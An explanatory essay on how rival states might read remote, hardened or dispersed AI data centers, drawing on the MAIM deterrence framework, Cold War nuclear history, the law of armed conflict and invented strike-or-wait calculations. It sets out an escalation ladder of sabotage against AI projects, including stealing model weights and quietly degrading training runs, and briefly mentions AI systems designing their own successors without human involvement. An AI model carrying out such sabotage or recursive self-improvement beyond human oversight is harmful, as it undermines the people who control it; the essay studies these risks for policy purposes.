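# Remote and Hardened AI Data Centers as Signals to Rival States

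## What the measures are and why rivals watch them

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest sites now matter to national power, and strategists disagree about how states should protect them. Some propose building them far from cities, while others propose fortifying them against sabotage, drones or missiles. Rival governments can see both measures but have to guess at the reasons for them.

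Suppose a foreign analyst finds a large new data center in a satellite image. It stands in a desert, hours from any city, and part of it is underground. The owner may simply want to protect an investment of tens of billions of dollars from a cheap drone. More alarmingly, the same image could show a government trying to build a decisive technology before anyone else, at a site hardened against rivals it expects to try to stop it. This example is invented, but the United Arab Emirates is rethinking how and where to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus after the Iran war, according to the Reuters story *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

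The alarming reading concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A breakout project is a state's attempt to gain lasting dominance by reaching superintelligence before rivals can respond.

The debate covers three protective measures, which affect an attacker differently. Remote siting means placing a data center far from population centers. It gives the building no physical protection, and it may even make a strike easier to order, since fewer bystanders would die. Hardening means physical protection against attack, such as blast-resistant concrete, air defenses or burial, and it makes a strike less likely to work. Dispersal means spreading computing capacity over many sites, so that no single strike removes most of it and an attacker has to find and hit many buildings. A state can adopt any of these without the others. The desert building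 combines remote siting with hardening, so it is harder to destroy, though its location may make a strike easier to order. Thick concrete does almost nothing to stop hackers and thieves, and protection against them is a separate matter called information security.

### What an observer can learn from outside

Engineers describe the size of a data center by the electricity it can draw. One gigawatt would supply around a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a guide to the research group Epoch AI's public catalog of large AI sites. A one-gigawatt site would cost about $30 billion, including chips, according to the cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

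A state would struggle to hide such a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above roughly 10 megawatts, because cooling equipment at that scale looks out of place on such a small building. They caution that the figure rests on a single open study and that deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Satellites also need no permission from the country they observe, whereas aircraft must enter its airspace and inspectors need its consent. A rival can therefore watch a data center's location and construction, whether or not these are what it most wants to know.

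Analysts can learn a good deal about a data center's capacity from satellite images. Epoch AI's researchers look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation, then estimate the site's power from the cooling equipment. On one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. But outsiders still do not know for sure who uses the chips, even though the owner is a well-known company and local governments in the United States publish building permits. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site's user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

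The purpose of a site is hard to see because very different jobs can use the same facilities. Training produces a new model by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of chips for days or months. Inference runs a finished model to answer people's requests. The two have comparable power requirements, as *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains, so the size of the substation does not reveal which one a site is doing. They can even share hardware. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data center in which user requests have priority and training jobs use the remaining capacity. A defense ministry could rent time on the same racks, and a gigawatt could be switched from consumer chatbots to military analysis or a new frontier model without new construction. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International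 Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, although infrared images may reveal that a site is running.

A power meter at the site would reveal more. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, so the facility's power draw rises and falls in a regular pattern that inference lacks. In power traces generated by a mathematical model, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this pattern to detect at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, provided the operator did not try to hide them. Nobody has yet shown the same result at a working site. Someone would also have to install the meter at the facility and keep it out of the operator's control, which a rival cannot do by satellite. Even a perfect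 meter would only distinguish training from inference, so a rival still could not tell whether a run was meant to produce a better shopping assistant or superintelligence.

### Why a rival might do more than watch

The best-known argument that rivals would act on their suspicions dates from March 2025. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from a simple dilemma. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, the state can dominate everyone else. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, its rivals included. Rivals lose either way, so they will not sit and wait. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google; Alexandr Wang at the time ran the data company Scale AI.)

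They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a deterrence regime in which states hold back from breakout because rivals would sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike because the other would destroy it in return. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which answers an attack that has already happened, MAIM relies on preventive attack, an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. It therefore depends on a judgment about what an unfinished project will become.

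Sabotage need not mean missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of escalation, which runs roughly as follows.

| Rung | What the rival does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' messages, breaks into staff devices, spies on facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Steals model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), quietly degrades training runs, makes chips fail more often |
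| Overt cyberattack | Hacks data centers or the power plants that feed them, deletes code |
| Kinetic attack | Uses physical force, such as a drone or missile strike, on data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centers at once, threatens targets unrelated to AI |

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that every state know the rungs of the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. It considers kinetic attacks probably unnecessary because the lower rungs would be enough. Training runs are erratic even when nothing is wrong, which can help a saboteur avoid detection.

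Remote siting and hardening matter only on the upper rungs of the escalation ladder, since neither stops a hacker or a bribed employee. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites to keep cities away from a possible attack, but warn against fortification because even rumors of it could frighten a rival.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but they support the claim mostly by analogy to nuclear deterrence and to Stuxnet, the computer worm that aimed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. Neither case involved one nuclear power wrecking another's most valuable building, so the claim is open to question. But even a weaker version would make a data center in the desert interesting. On their account, a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, whether or not that belief is right. They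 imagine an American superintelligence project as a desert compound "easily observed by satellite" that would be bound to alarm Beijing.

### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard account of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. States can seldom protect themselves as harmlessly as a householder who puts bars on the windows. Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended.

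Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and nearly disappears when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Peaceful states can then recognize one another, and an aggressor reveals itself by building what a peaceful state would not. States do look for such signs. In Jervis's example, a new railway or port alarms the neighbors more if it has no commercial value, since only a military motive can then explain it. The same reasoning would make a gigawatt data center with millions of paying customers less worrying than one with no visible customers. Jervis added that these inferences often go wrong, because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

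In his worst case, attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive postures from defensive ones, so peaceful states arm just as aggressors do. Data centers may be close to this case. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that no one can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and outside observers can learn little about its purpose from the exterior. The comparison is loose, though, because destroying a data center does not amount to conquering a country.

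Hardening is an ambiguous signal of a state's intentions. A fortification cannot move, and Jervis treated immobility as the clearest mark of a defensive system. But he also pointed out that criminals wear bulletproof vests and that Hitler built a line of forts just as the French did. Fortifying one border can help a state put pressure on countries elsewhere. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer aid them by entering German territory, and would change their foreign policies accordingly.

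Nuclear deterrence, Jervis wrote, reverses common sense. If peace rests on each side's ability to destroy the other's cities, then defending cities is a threat, because the defended side could attack without fearing retaliation. Jervis therefore classed city defenses as predominantly offensive. He classed hardened missile sites as purely defensive, since they protect a state's ability to retaliate and do not make a first strike easier.

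Hardening a data center could be stabilizing or destabilizing. If MAIM holds and the site houses a breakout project, the rival's ability to wreck it keeps the peace, so putting concrete over the chips is destabilizing, like putting a shield over a city. If the site serves ordinary customers, or holds only what a state needs to keep pace, the concrete is stabilizing, more like that of a missile silo. Both kinds of site might use the same concrete.

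### When a signal carries information

An observer learns something from an act only if innocent and aggressive builders differ in how likely they are to do it. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a site houses a breakout project, then discovers that the builder is putting it underground. Suppose also that 60% of breakout projects would go underground. If 60% of ordinary data centers would too, the rival's estimate should stay at 10%. If only 5% of ordinary data centers would, the estimate should rise to about 57%. If a wave of drone attacks increased that share to 30%, the same discovery should raise the estimate from 10% to only about 18%. How alarming burial looks therefore depends heavily on how often harmless owners do it, which can change within a year.

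The same logic applies to signals that a builder sends on purpose. A state with a harmless data center would say it is harmless, but so would a state with a breakout project, so words alone are weak evidence. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a message credible. They can sink costs, by spending money up front that they will not get back, as when they mobilize troops, or they can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they go back on their word.

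*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a costly signal distinguishes a resolved sender only if an unresolved one is unlikely to send it. Burying a data center is expensive, but a breakout project would gladly do it, and so might a commercial owner in a war zone. Leaving a site exposed is a more promising signal of innocence, because exposure is most dangerous for a builder who expects rivals to target the site. It still carries some risk for an innocent owner who fears an ordinary war.

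Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offense and defense are distinguishable and evenly matched. In Montgomery's account, when defense has the advantage, every state adopts defensive capabilities, so adopting them reveals little about motives, and a peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove its intentions. Leaving its most valuable computing site undefended would be one such concession.

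People hold four competing views on what a rival should conclude when a state builds its largest AI data centers in remote places or hardens them. Advocates of remote siting say it spares civilians while leaving the site within a rival's reach, so it should calm fears more than it raises them. Opponents of fortification say a shielded data center looks like a bid for dominance, because the shield weakens the threat of attack that deters breakout. Defenders of hardening see it as an ordinary precaution for anyone with valuable property, and think sites that can survive an attack make states less likely to act hastily in a crisis. Skeptics doubt that rivals can learn much from a site's location or fortification, and would look instead at how its chips are being used.

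## The case for building far from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states should build large AI data centers in remote areas. Under MAIM these centers are potential targets, and building them far from cities would keep an attack from endangering those cities. The argument draws on the nuclear-era principle of city avoidance, under which the superpowers deliberately placed missile silos and command facilities far from major population centers.

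Advocates of remote siting want data centers to remain as vulnerable to attack as they would be elsewhere. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that rival superintelligence projects should stay visible and vulnerable to each other because that weakens any bid for dominance. The case for remote siting relies on a reading of Cold War history that is only partly right.

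### Why the missile silos went where they did

From the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, the United States kept 1,000 underground silos for the Minuteman, its most common land-based nuclear missile. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missiles on the Great Plains* gives three main reasons for putting silos on the plains. The shortest route to the Soviet Union ran over the North Pole, sites far from the coasts had more warning of missiles fired from submarines, and fewer people would be at direct risk there.

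A second history, the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Deployment and Site Selection*, gives more weight to missile range. By its account, the Air Force first considered sites as far south as Georgia, Texas and Oklahoma, but turned north when early models fell short of their intended range of 5,500 miles. In 1960 it chose the area around Great Falls, Montana, for the first field. Few people lived there who could be killed in an accident or attack, and the area also had a good road network and plenty of public land that was easy to acquire.

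The Air Force put another missile, the Titan II, much closer to cities. It based 18 each near Little Rock, Wichita and Tucson. In June 1960 the Arizona Daily Star reported that the Tucson silos would stand 20 to 35 miles from the city. James McDonald, a physicist at the University of Arizona, led the Committee Against Ringing Tucson With Titans. He wanted the silos east of the city, so that the wind would carry radioactive fallout away from it. He lost, and most of Tucson welcomed the $80 million project for the money it would bring, according to Phoenix Magazine's *Tucson's Titanic Warheads*.

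The claim about command facilities is also only partly true. The Minuteman launch control centers were on the plains with the missiles, but the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the whole force, was just outside Omaha. American planners weighed distance from cities against range, roads and cost, and sometimes built near cities anyway.

The argument can still hold, since fewer people near a target means fewer deaths whatever the Air Force did in 1960. But the differences between silos and data centers matter more than the historical record. Minuteman silos were not only remote but also underground and several miles apart, so an attacker had to destroy each one separately, and any that survived could fire back. Hendrycks and colleagues adopt the remoteness without the hardening or dispersal, and a few missiles could wreck an isolated, unprotected data center.

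The weapons differ too. An attacker would have aimed nuclear warheads at the silos, and fallout can drift for hundreds of miles, which is why McDonald thought 20 miles was too close. A conventional strike on a data center causes blast and fire but no fallout, so a site a few miles outside a town would spare almost as many people as a site in the desert. Humanitarian concerns are a strong reason not to build in a dense neighborhood, but they do not require a remote site.

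### McNamara's speech and the Soviet reading

In nuclear strategy, city avoidance also means an attacker's policy of not targeting cities. The best-known statement of this policy is *The No-Cities Doctrine* (McNamara, 1962), a speech that US defense secretary Robert McNamara gave at the University of Michigan in June 1962. He said that if the Soviet Union launched a major attack on the Western alliance, the main aim of American nuclear strikes should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not its civilian population. The United States would hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet society if it had to, which McNamara said would give Soviet leaders the strongest possible incentive to spare American cities.

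Khrushchev and his military leaders dismissed the speech as an attempt to write rules for nuclear war. That July, Marshal Vasily Sokolovskii, who edited the leading Soviet book on strategy, wrote in the army newspaper that the speech was practical evidence of preparation for a preventive war. Kahan and Long (1972) conclude in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that the speech worsened Soviet fears of an American first strike.

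The Soviet inference had some logic. A country that fires second will hit many silos that are already empty, so a plan to destroy the enemy's missiles looks like a plan to fire first. The 1963 second edition of Sokolovskii's book made this case and argued that such a strategy could work only with surprise.

The same edition also objected that most military targets stood in or near cities, so the new rules made sense only if the United States and its allies moved their bases out. Citing the Western press, it added that the Soviet Union would conclude from such a move that the United States was preparing to attack. This is the closest Cold War parallel to the worry about remote data centers. Moving targets away from cities protects civilians, but a government might also do it if it expected its own planned actions to provoke an attack.

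These books and articles are imperfect evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. Soviet writers had good reason to discredit McNamara's idea in public, since their country had fewer long-range missiles and could not easily fight the kind of war he described. Private Soviet assessments may have been calmer.

The timing also made the speech sound worse to the Soviets. As Kahan and Long recount, Washington had recently revealed that the Soviet long-range missile force was tiny, and the Soviets now knew that the Americans could locate it. The Kennedy administration had nonetheless tripled the rate at which it built missile submarines and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. In early 1962 Kennedy had said that in some circumstances the United States must be prepared to use nuclear weapons at the start of a conflict. Soviet officials, whose missile force was small and exposed, could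 hear a promise to aim at forces and not cities as a threat.

McNamara replied later that year that the implications were exactly the opposite, because a country sure of surviving a first strike has no need to rush. But the speech had caused a furor, and he soon played the idea down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011). He had warned in the speech that nations misjudge how others will interpret their actions.

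If rivals judge data centers in the same way, they will interpret remote siting in light of everything else the builder is doing. A state that was far ahead in AI chips and talked openly of winning a race would get little credit for moving its data centers away from cities, though a state that was level with its rivals might get more.

### The legal duty to keep targets away from people

A state may also have a legal reason, unrelated to superintelligence, to keep targets away from cities. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to a conflict to avoid, to the maximum extent feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Each party must also try to move civilians under its control away from such objectives and take other precautions to protect them. Lawyers call these passive precautions because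 they are the duty of the side that may come under attack.

The treaty binds the states that have joined it, including China and Russia. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the strikes of March 2026. These three states still have a similar duty under customary law, which binds all states because states generally follow it as law. Every party to a conflict must take feasible precautions to protect its civilians from attacks. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, and a government may take the success of its military operations into account, so it has wide discretion in deciding which precautions to take.

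Article 58's limits on location also apply only to military objectives, which most data centers are not. Under the accepted definition, as Just Security sets it out, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

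Whether a data center is a lawful target usually depends on whether armed forces are using it or will use it. A data center that processes intelligence or runs military AI qualifies, while one that only stores personnel files on civilian park rangers does not. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target, because the particular building has to serve the military. A data center also does not qualify just because it once trained a model that soldiers now use. When in doubt, an attacker must presume that the building is civilian.

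This standard is hard to apply from outside. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard asserted that the Amazon sites it struck supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities." The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Just Security reaches no verdict, because nobody has published evidence of whether any military was using those buildings. SMEX, a digital-rights organization, holds that data centers should never be lawful targets, but it also wants governments and operators to take precautions to keep them from becoming targets.

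Civilian servers are at greater risk when they share a building with military ones. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, told The Intercept (2026) that under the dominant legal view the entire building can become a military objective once it makes an effective contribution to military action. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian servers inside when they weigh the harm of an attack against its military value, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does.

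Distance does little to protect the people who depend on those servers. A data center in the desert can hold the records of hospitals and banks hundreds of miles away. When Iranian drones hit the Amazon sites, people across the United Arab Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Just Security suggests that armed forces could stay off commercial servers, as South Korea tried to do by building a dedicated defense data center, or at least keep their work separate from health and banking data. To protect civilians, a government would need to separate these uses as well as build on an empty site.

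The legal duty in Article 58 gives a state an innocent reason to put a military data center in a remote place, since any careful government might do so. But a state that cites the article to explain a remote site implies to rivals that it considers the building a military objective. A commercial owner has no such duty and usually builds in the countryside for land and power.

The law also fits badly with the strikes that MAIM threatens. An attacker may not strike for an advantage that is only potential or indeterminate, and a fear that some training run might lead to superintelligence seems close to that. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the stakes, and argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can itself be an act of war. Even if they are right, that would settle only whether a state may use force. The rules on targets bind aggressor and victim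 equally, as Just Security notes, so the attacker would still have to show that the particular data center was a military objective.

### How remoteness changes an attacker's choice

Building a data center far from cities reduces the legal and political consequences of attacking it. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so a strike on a data center might be unlawful in a city but lawful in a desert. The desert strike would also provoke less outrage abroad and perhaps less demand for revenge in the country that was hit.

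Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a rival values stopping a real breakout project at 100 units. It would lose 20 units through retaliation and reduced trade if it struck any site, and another 30 if the strike killed hundreds of city residents. The rival then gains on average from striking a city data center only if it is more than 50% sure that the site houses a breakout project, compared with 20% for a remote one.

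That drop gives a government planning a breakout more reason to expect an attack, which is what MAIM's supporters want, but it also makes a mistaken attack on an innocent owner more likely. Outsiders cannot easily tell what a data center is for, so suspicions between 20% and 50% could be common.

Whether remote siting saves lives overall depends on what happens after a strike. In the next table, which also uses invented numbers, a strike kills 500 people at a city site and 10 at a remote one, and a wider war would kill a million.

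| Chance that a strike leads to a wider war | Expected deaths per strike, city site | Expected deaths per strike, remote site | How much more often strikes could happen before remote siting cost lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None at either site | 500 | 10 | 50 times as often |
| 1% at either site | 10,500 | 10,010 | About 5% more often |
| 2% at a city site, 1% at a remote site | 20,500 | 10,010 | About twice as often |

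If strikes on data centers never grow into wider wars, remote siting is clearly worth it. If they occasionally do, wherever the site is, expected deaths depend mostly on the number of strikes and hardly at all on how many people live nearby. Remote siting regains much of its advantage if civilian deaths are what turn a strike into a war. That seems plausible between two nuclear powers, but nobody has evidence from a strike by one such power on another's data center. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that attacks on data centers risk expanding the borders of a conflict.

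Supporters of MAIM can reply that an exposed data center gives a frightened rival a limited way to act against it, and so less reason to start a war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the rival believing that it will still be able to strike later.

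That belief is hard to create through location alone. A remote, unprotected site looks like an acceptance of vulnerability because its owner has given up the protection that having civilians nearby might provide. But the owner gives up little if it was going to build in the countryside anyway, so a breakout project would make the same choice. Empty land also has room for air defenses, which the owner could add later, so a rival would have to keep checking that the site remained unprotected.

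### The desert compound

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a remote compound in the desert to alarm China. They describe it while criticizing the Manhattan Project for superintelligence proposed by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. As they picture it, the government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defense, to send AI chips to the compound, where top researchers would work. The stated goal would be a strategic monopoly.

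The compound is far from any city, easy to see by satellite, and vulnerable to attack, all of which the same authors recommend. The alarm therefore comes from its declared aim, the government's seizure of chips for a single project, and the researchers' move to the desert along with the machines, rather than from its location.

Researchers can use a distant data center over a network, so building far from cities requires moving only the hardware and a small operating staff. The main reason to move the researchers too would be secrecy, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relocating them to an isolated site to stop leaks. They call this ineffective and self-destructive, and think it would raise the risk of escalation under MAIM.

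A rival could observe some of these differences. Companies would notice if the government took their chips, and foreign intelligence services would probably notice if hundreds of well-known scientists moved to the same desert. The declared aim is less useful, because a government could keep it secret. For the remaining cases, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on inspections to identify data centers that only run consumer services. Rivals would demand these inspections under threat of sabotage.

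The harder case between the two would be a private company building a gigawatt campus in the desert with its own money, while keeping its researchers in San Francisco and selling chatbots to millions of people. The campus would match the recommended kind of site in every respect. But Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most leading AI companies are planning for one, and it could run on the same campus as the chatbots.

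## The case that fortified data centers look like a bid for dominance

Suppose the owner of that desert campus starts covering it with thick concrete. The chips and chatbots stay the same, but a rival that was content to watch because it could always disable the campus later now has to wonder how much longer it will be able to. Opponents of fortification think the rival would reasonably suspect the owner of attempting a breakout, or at least of wanting to keep that option open.

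MAIM does not depend on trust, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals have no basis for it. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. If a rival cannot rely on promises, its only reassurance is its ability to damage the data center, and hardening reduces that ability whatever the owner intends.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they explain why such promises are weak. Even if a government set up penalties for breaking its promise, the gains from dominating every other country could far exceed penalties that look large today. A president who sincerely means to show restraint may also lose the next election, leaving a hardened data center to a successor, or may think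 differently once dominance is within reach.

Strategists' own advice also makes hardening look suspicious. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists policies separately for people who want the United States to race to superintelligence and for people who prefer MAIM. The racing list includes hardening data centers in advance and investing in training spread over many sites. The MAIM list includes building data centers in remote places and stopping short of the strictest information security, so that rivals can see what is going on. A Chinese analyst who saw the United States hardening its largest sites might well conclude that it was following the racing list.

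Hendrycks and Khoja also consider a state that hardens its project after rivals have demanded transparency and tried limited sabotage. They think this would amply confirm that the state was belligerent, and that others could then justifiably consider stronger action. But any owner would want to protect a data center that had just been attacked, so hardening alone is weak evidence of belligerence. Refusing transparency is better evidence, because an innocent owner could try to end the sabotage by letting inspectors in, although one with valuable trade secrets might still refuse.

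### The comparison with missile defense

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare hardening with anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defenses, which shoot down incoming warheads. As Jervis argued, such defenses threaten rivals because a protected state could attack without fearing retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defenses and allowed each side two small defended areas, reduced to one by a 1974 protocol. Hendrycks and colleagues think fortified AI projects would unsettle rivals in the same way. They write that "rumors alone" of hardening could spark fear, and want states to reach formal understandings that nobody will fortify.

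Cold War history partly supports the worry about rumors. In the 1960s American intelligence analysts argued for years over whether a line of Soviet installations near Tallinn, in Estonia, was a missile defense. It turned out to be a defense against bombers, but by then the suspicion had strengthened the case for fitting several warheads to each American missile, so that some would get through.

But the same history counts against the idea that defenses provoke an attack. The Soviet Union did build a missile defense around Moscow, and the United States responded with more warheads and then a treaty, without bombing the construction sites. A rival alarmed by hardening could likewise develop weapons that penetrate deeper, or it could speed up its own AI program, though Patell and Guest note that frightened governments might develop AI more recklessly to keep pace.

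Hardening also protects much less than missile defense would have. Missile defense would have blunted retaliation against a homeland, so its owner could have started a nuclear war and hoped to survive. A hardened data center protects one project and leaves its owner's cities, ports and military bases exposed, so nuclear deterrence works as before. A rival that could not destroy the chips could still threaten targets unrelated to AI, a step included in the top rung of MAIM's escalation ladder.

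In one respect, though, hardening is a more serious threat to deterrence than missile defense, because MAIM relies on stopping a project rather than on retaliation. An imperfect missile defense leaves plenty of deterrence, since a handful of surviving warheads can destroy several cities, but even partial protection of a data center could reduce a crippling strike to a few weeks' delay.

Nuclear deterrence also has a clear red line. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists this among the reasons nuclear deterrence works. Everyone would know that a nuclear attack had happened, but no single event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Missile defense was also simpler to judge, because a working national shield would have weakened Soviet retaliation whatever Washington intended. Fortifying a data center threatens a rival only if a breakout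 project is inside, so the rival must first work out whether one is, a step the ABM comparison skips.

The strength of the comparison with missile defense depends above all on whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that had it alone might undermine nuclear deterrence entirely, perhaps with advanced missile defenses. In that case, hardening the project would protect the development of a national missile defense, and the rival's alarm would make sense. Delaney gives reasons for doubt. States can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and even an ingenious attack on launch sites might leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. If so, the owner of a superintelligence would still have to fear retaliation, and hardening would be much less like missile defense. Military planners who could not tell which view was right would probably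 prepare for the worse case.

### The window before a shield is finished

While a data center is being fortified, a rival can still strike it but expects to lose the chance soon. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a large data center would add several years to its construction. A rival watching the excavation by satellite would know roughly when that chance would end.

The window matters because it makes waiting less valuable. In the earlier invented example, a rival values stopping a real breakout project at 100 units and loses 20 by striking a remote site. If it is 30% sure that the site houses such a project, striking now is worth 10 units on average (30% of 100, minus 20). Waiting is worth 24 units on average if the rival is certain to learn the truth while it can still strike, because it will then attack only in the 30% of cases where the project is real, gaining 80 units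 each time.

| Chance that the rival learns the truth before the shield is finished | Value of striking now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the site stays exposed) | 10 | 24 |
| 50% | 10 | 12 |
| 25% | 10 | 6 |
| None | 10 | 0 |

With these numbers, the rival should wait if it has at least a 42% chance of learning the truth in time. Below that, it does better to strike, even though it is no more suspicious of the owner than before. This is the strongest part of the case against fortification because it applies even when the rival thinks the owner is probably innocent.

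The conclusion depends on the cost of a strike, however. If striking cost 60 units, the rival would have to be more than 60% sure of a breakout project before it attacked, even with the window about to close. Between nuclear powers the cost could be far higher. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Even so, they think a state might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly.

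Uncertainty can also hold a rival back. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether AI can deliver lasting dominance, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival put the chance of each at 50%, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. Using the numbers above and a strike costing 20 units, it would not attack even on the last day before the shield was finished.

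A half-built site is also a poor target. Until the chips arrive, a strike would mostly destroy excavation and concrete, which the owner could replace. The owner could keep training in its existing data centers above ground, and a rival that feared an imminent breakout would gain more by hitting those. The danger is greatest late in construction, when the expensive chips are being installed but the roof or air defenses are incomplete. An owner that wanted to avoid a strike could therefore leave the chips out until the protection was ready, although a suspicious rival would see this as what a breakout project would do.

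### When missiles are the only threat left

Hendrycks and colleagues expect hacking and covert sabotage to be enough, with missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that this will remain true. They argue that state-backed AI projects will probably have much better information security than today's companies and could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix bugs. Tighter physical security and AI-assisted surveillance could keep saboteurs out. If neither hacking nor covert sabotage worked, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation".

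In their example, a state has begun to hide its most advanced AI work. A rival wrongly concludes that the work is happening in a particular data center and considers firing missiles at it to uphold deterrence, at the risk of nuclear war. If the rival could have hacked the site instead, the same mistake might have ruined a training run there and perhaps revealed that the suspicion was wrong.

This problem can arise even when security is imperfect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that it may be enough if one frightened state lacks the skill to break in, or if hackers can't do enough damage once inside. They note that even in wars involving leading cyber powers, few cyberattacks have had a very large effect. So the lower rungs of the escalation ladder may already be weaker than MAIM's supporters assume.

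Their argument is about information security and protection from saboteurs, so it applies equally to a data center in an ordinary warehouse with excellent security. By itself, it gives no reason to avoid blast-resistant concrete. Hardening protects against a higher level of escalation, because it makes conventional missiles less effective. A state that adopted both kinds of protection would leave a determined rival with very few ways to stop the project. Delaney's list of possible Chinese attacks on American AI escalates from conventional missiles to tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and then to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics over a huge area.

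Rivals would not necessarily escalate that far. Delaney expects an attack to become much less likely with each step up the list, partly because China would fear fierce retaliation. China might also decide it had no need to attack because it expected to catch up with American AI or steal the models. Stronger protection therefore makes the remaining attacks more destructive but less likely, and the overall danger depends on which effect is larger. Nobody has good evidence on that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence on these grounds, because a race to build human-level AI could also lead to nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which path is riskier.

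The argument implies that states would have to leave their AI projects somewhat vulnerable to hacking to keep the less violent options open, which is why Delaney puts weaker information security on the MAIM list. This vulnerability would also reassure rivals, because a state that can steal the leader's models is unlikely to fall far behind. But it could help criminals or terrorists steal a dangerous model, and few companies would accept it willingly.

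### Proposals that give rivals grounds for suspicion

A rival that suspects an American bid for dominance can point to published proposals. The first main recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission defines AGI as systems that match or beat humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which comes close to superintelligence. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

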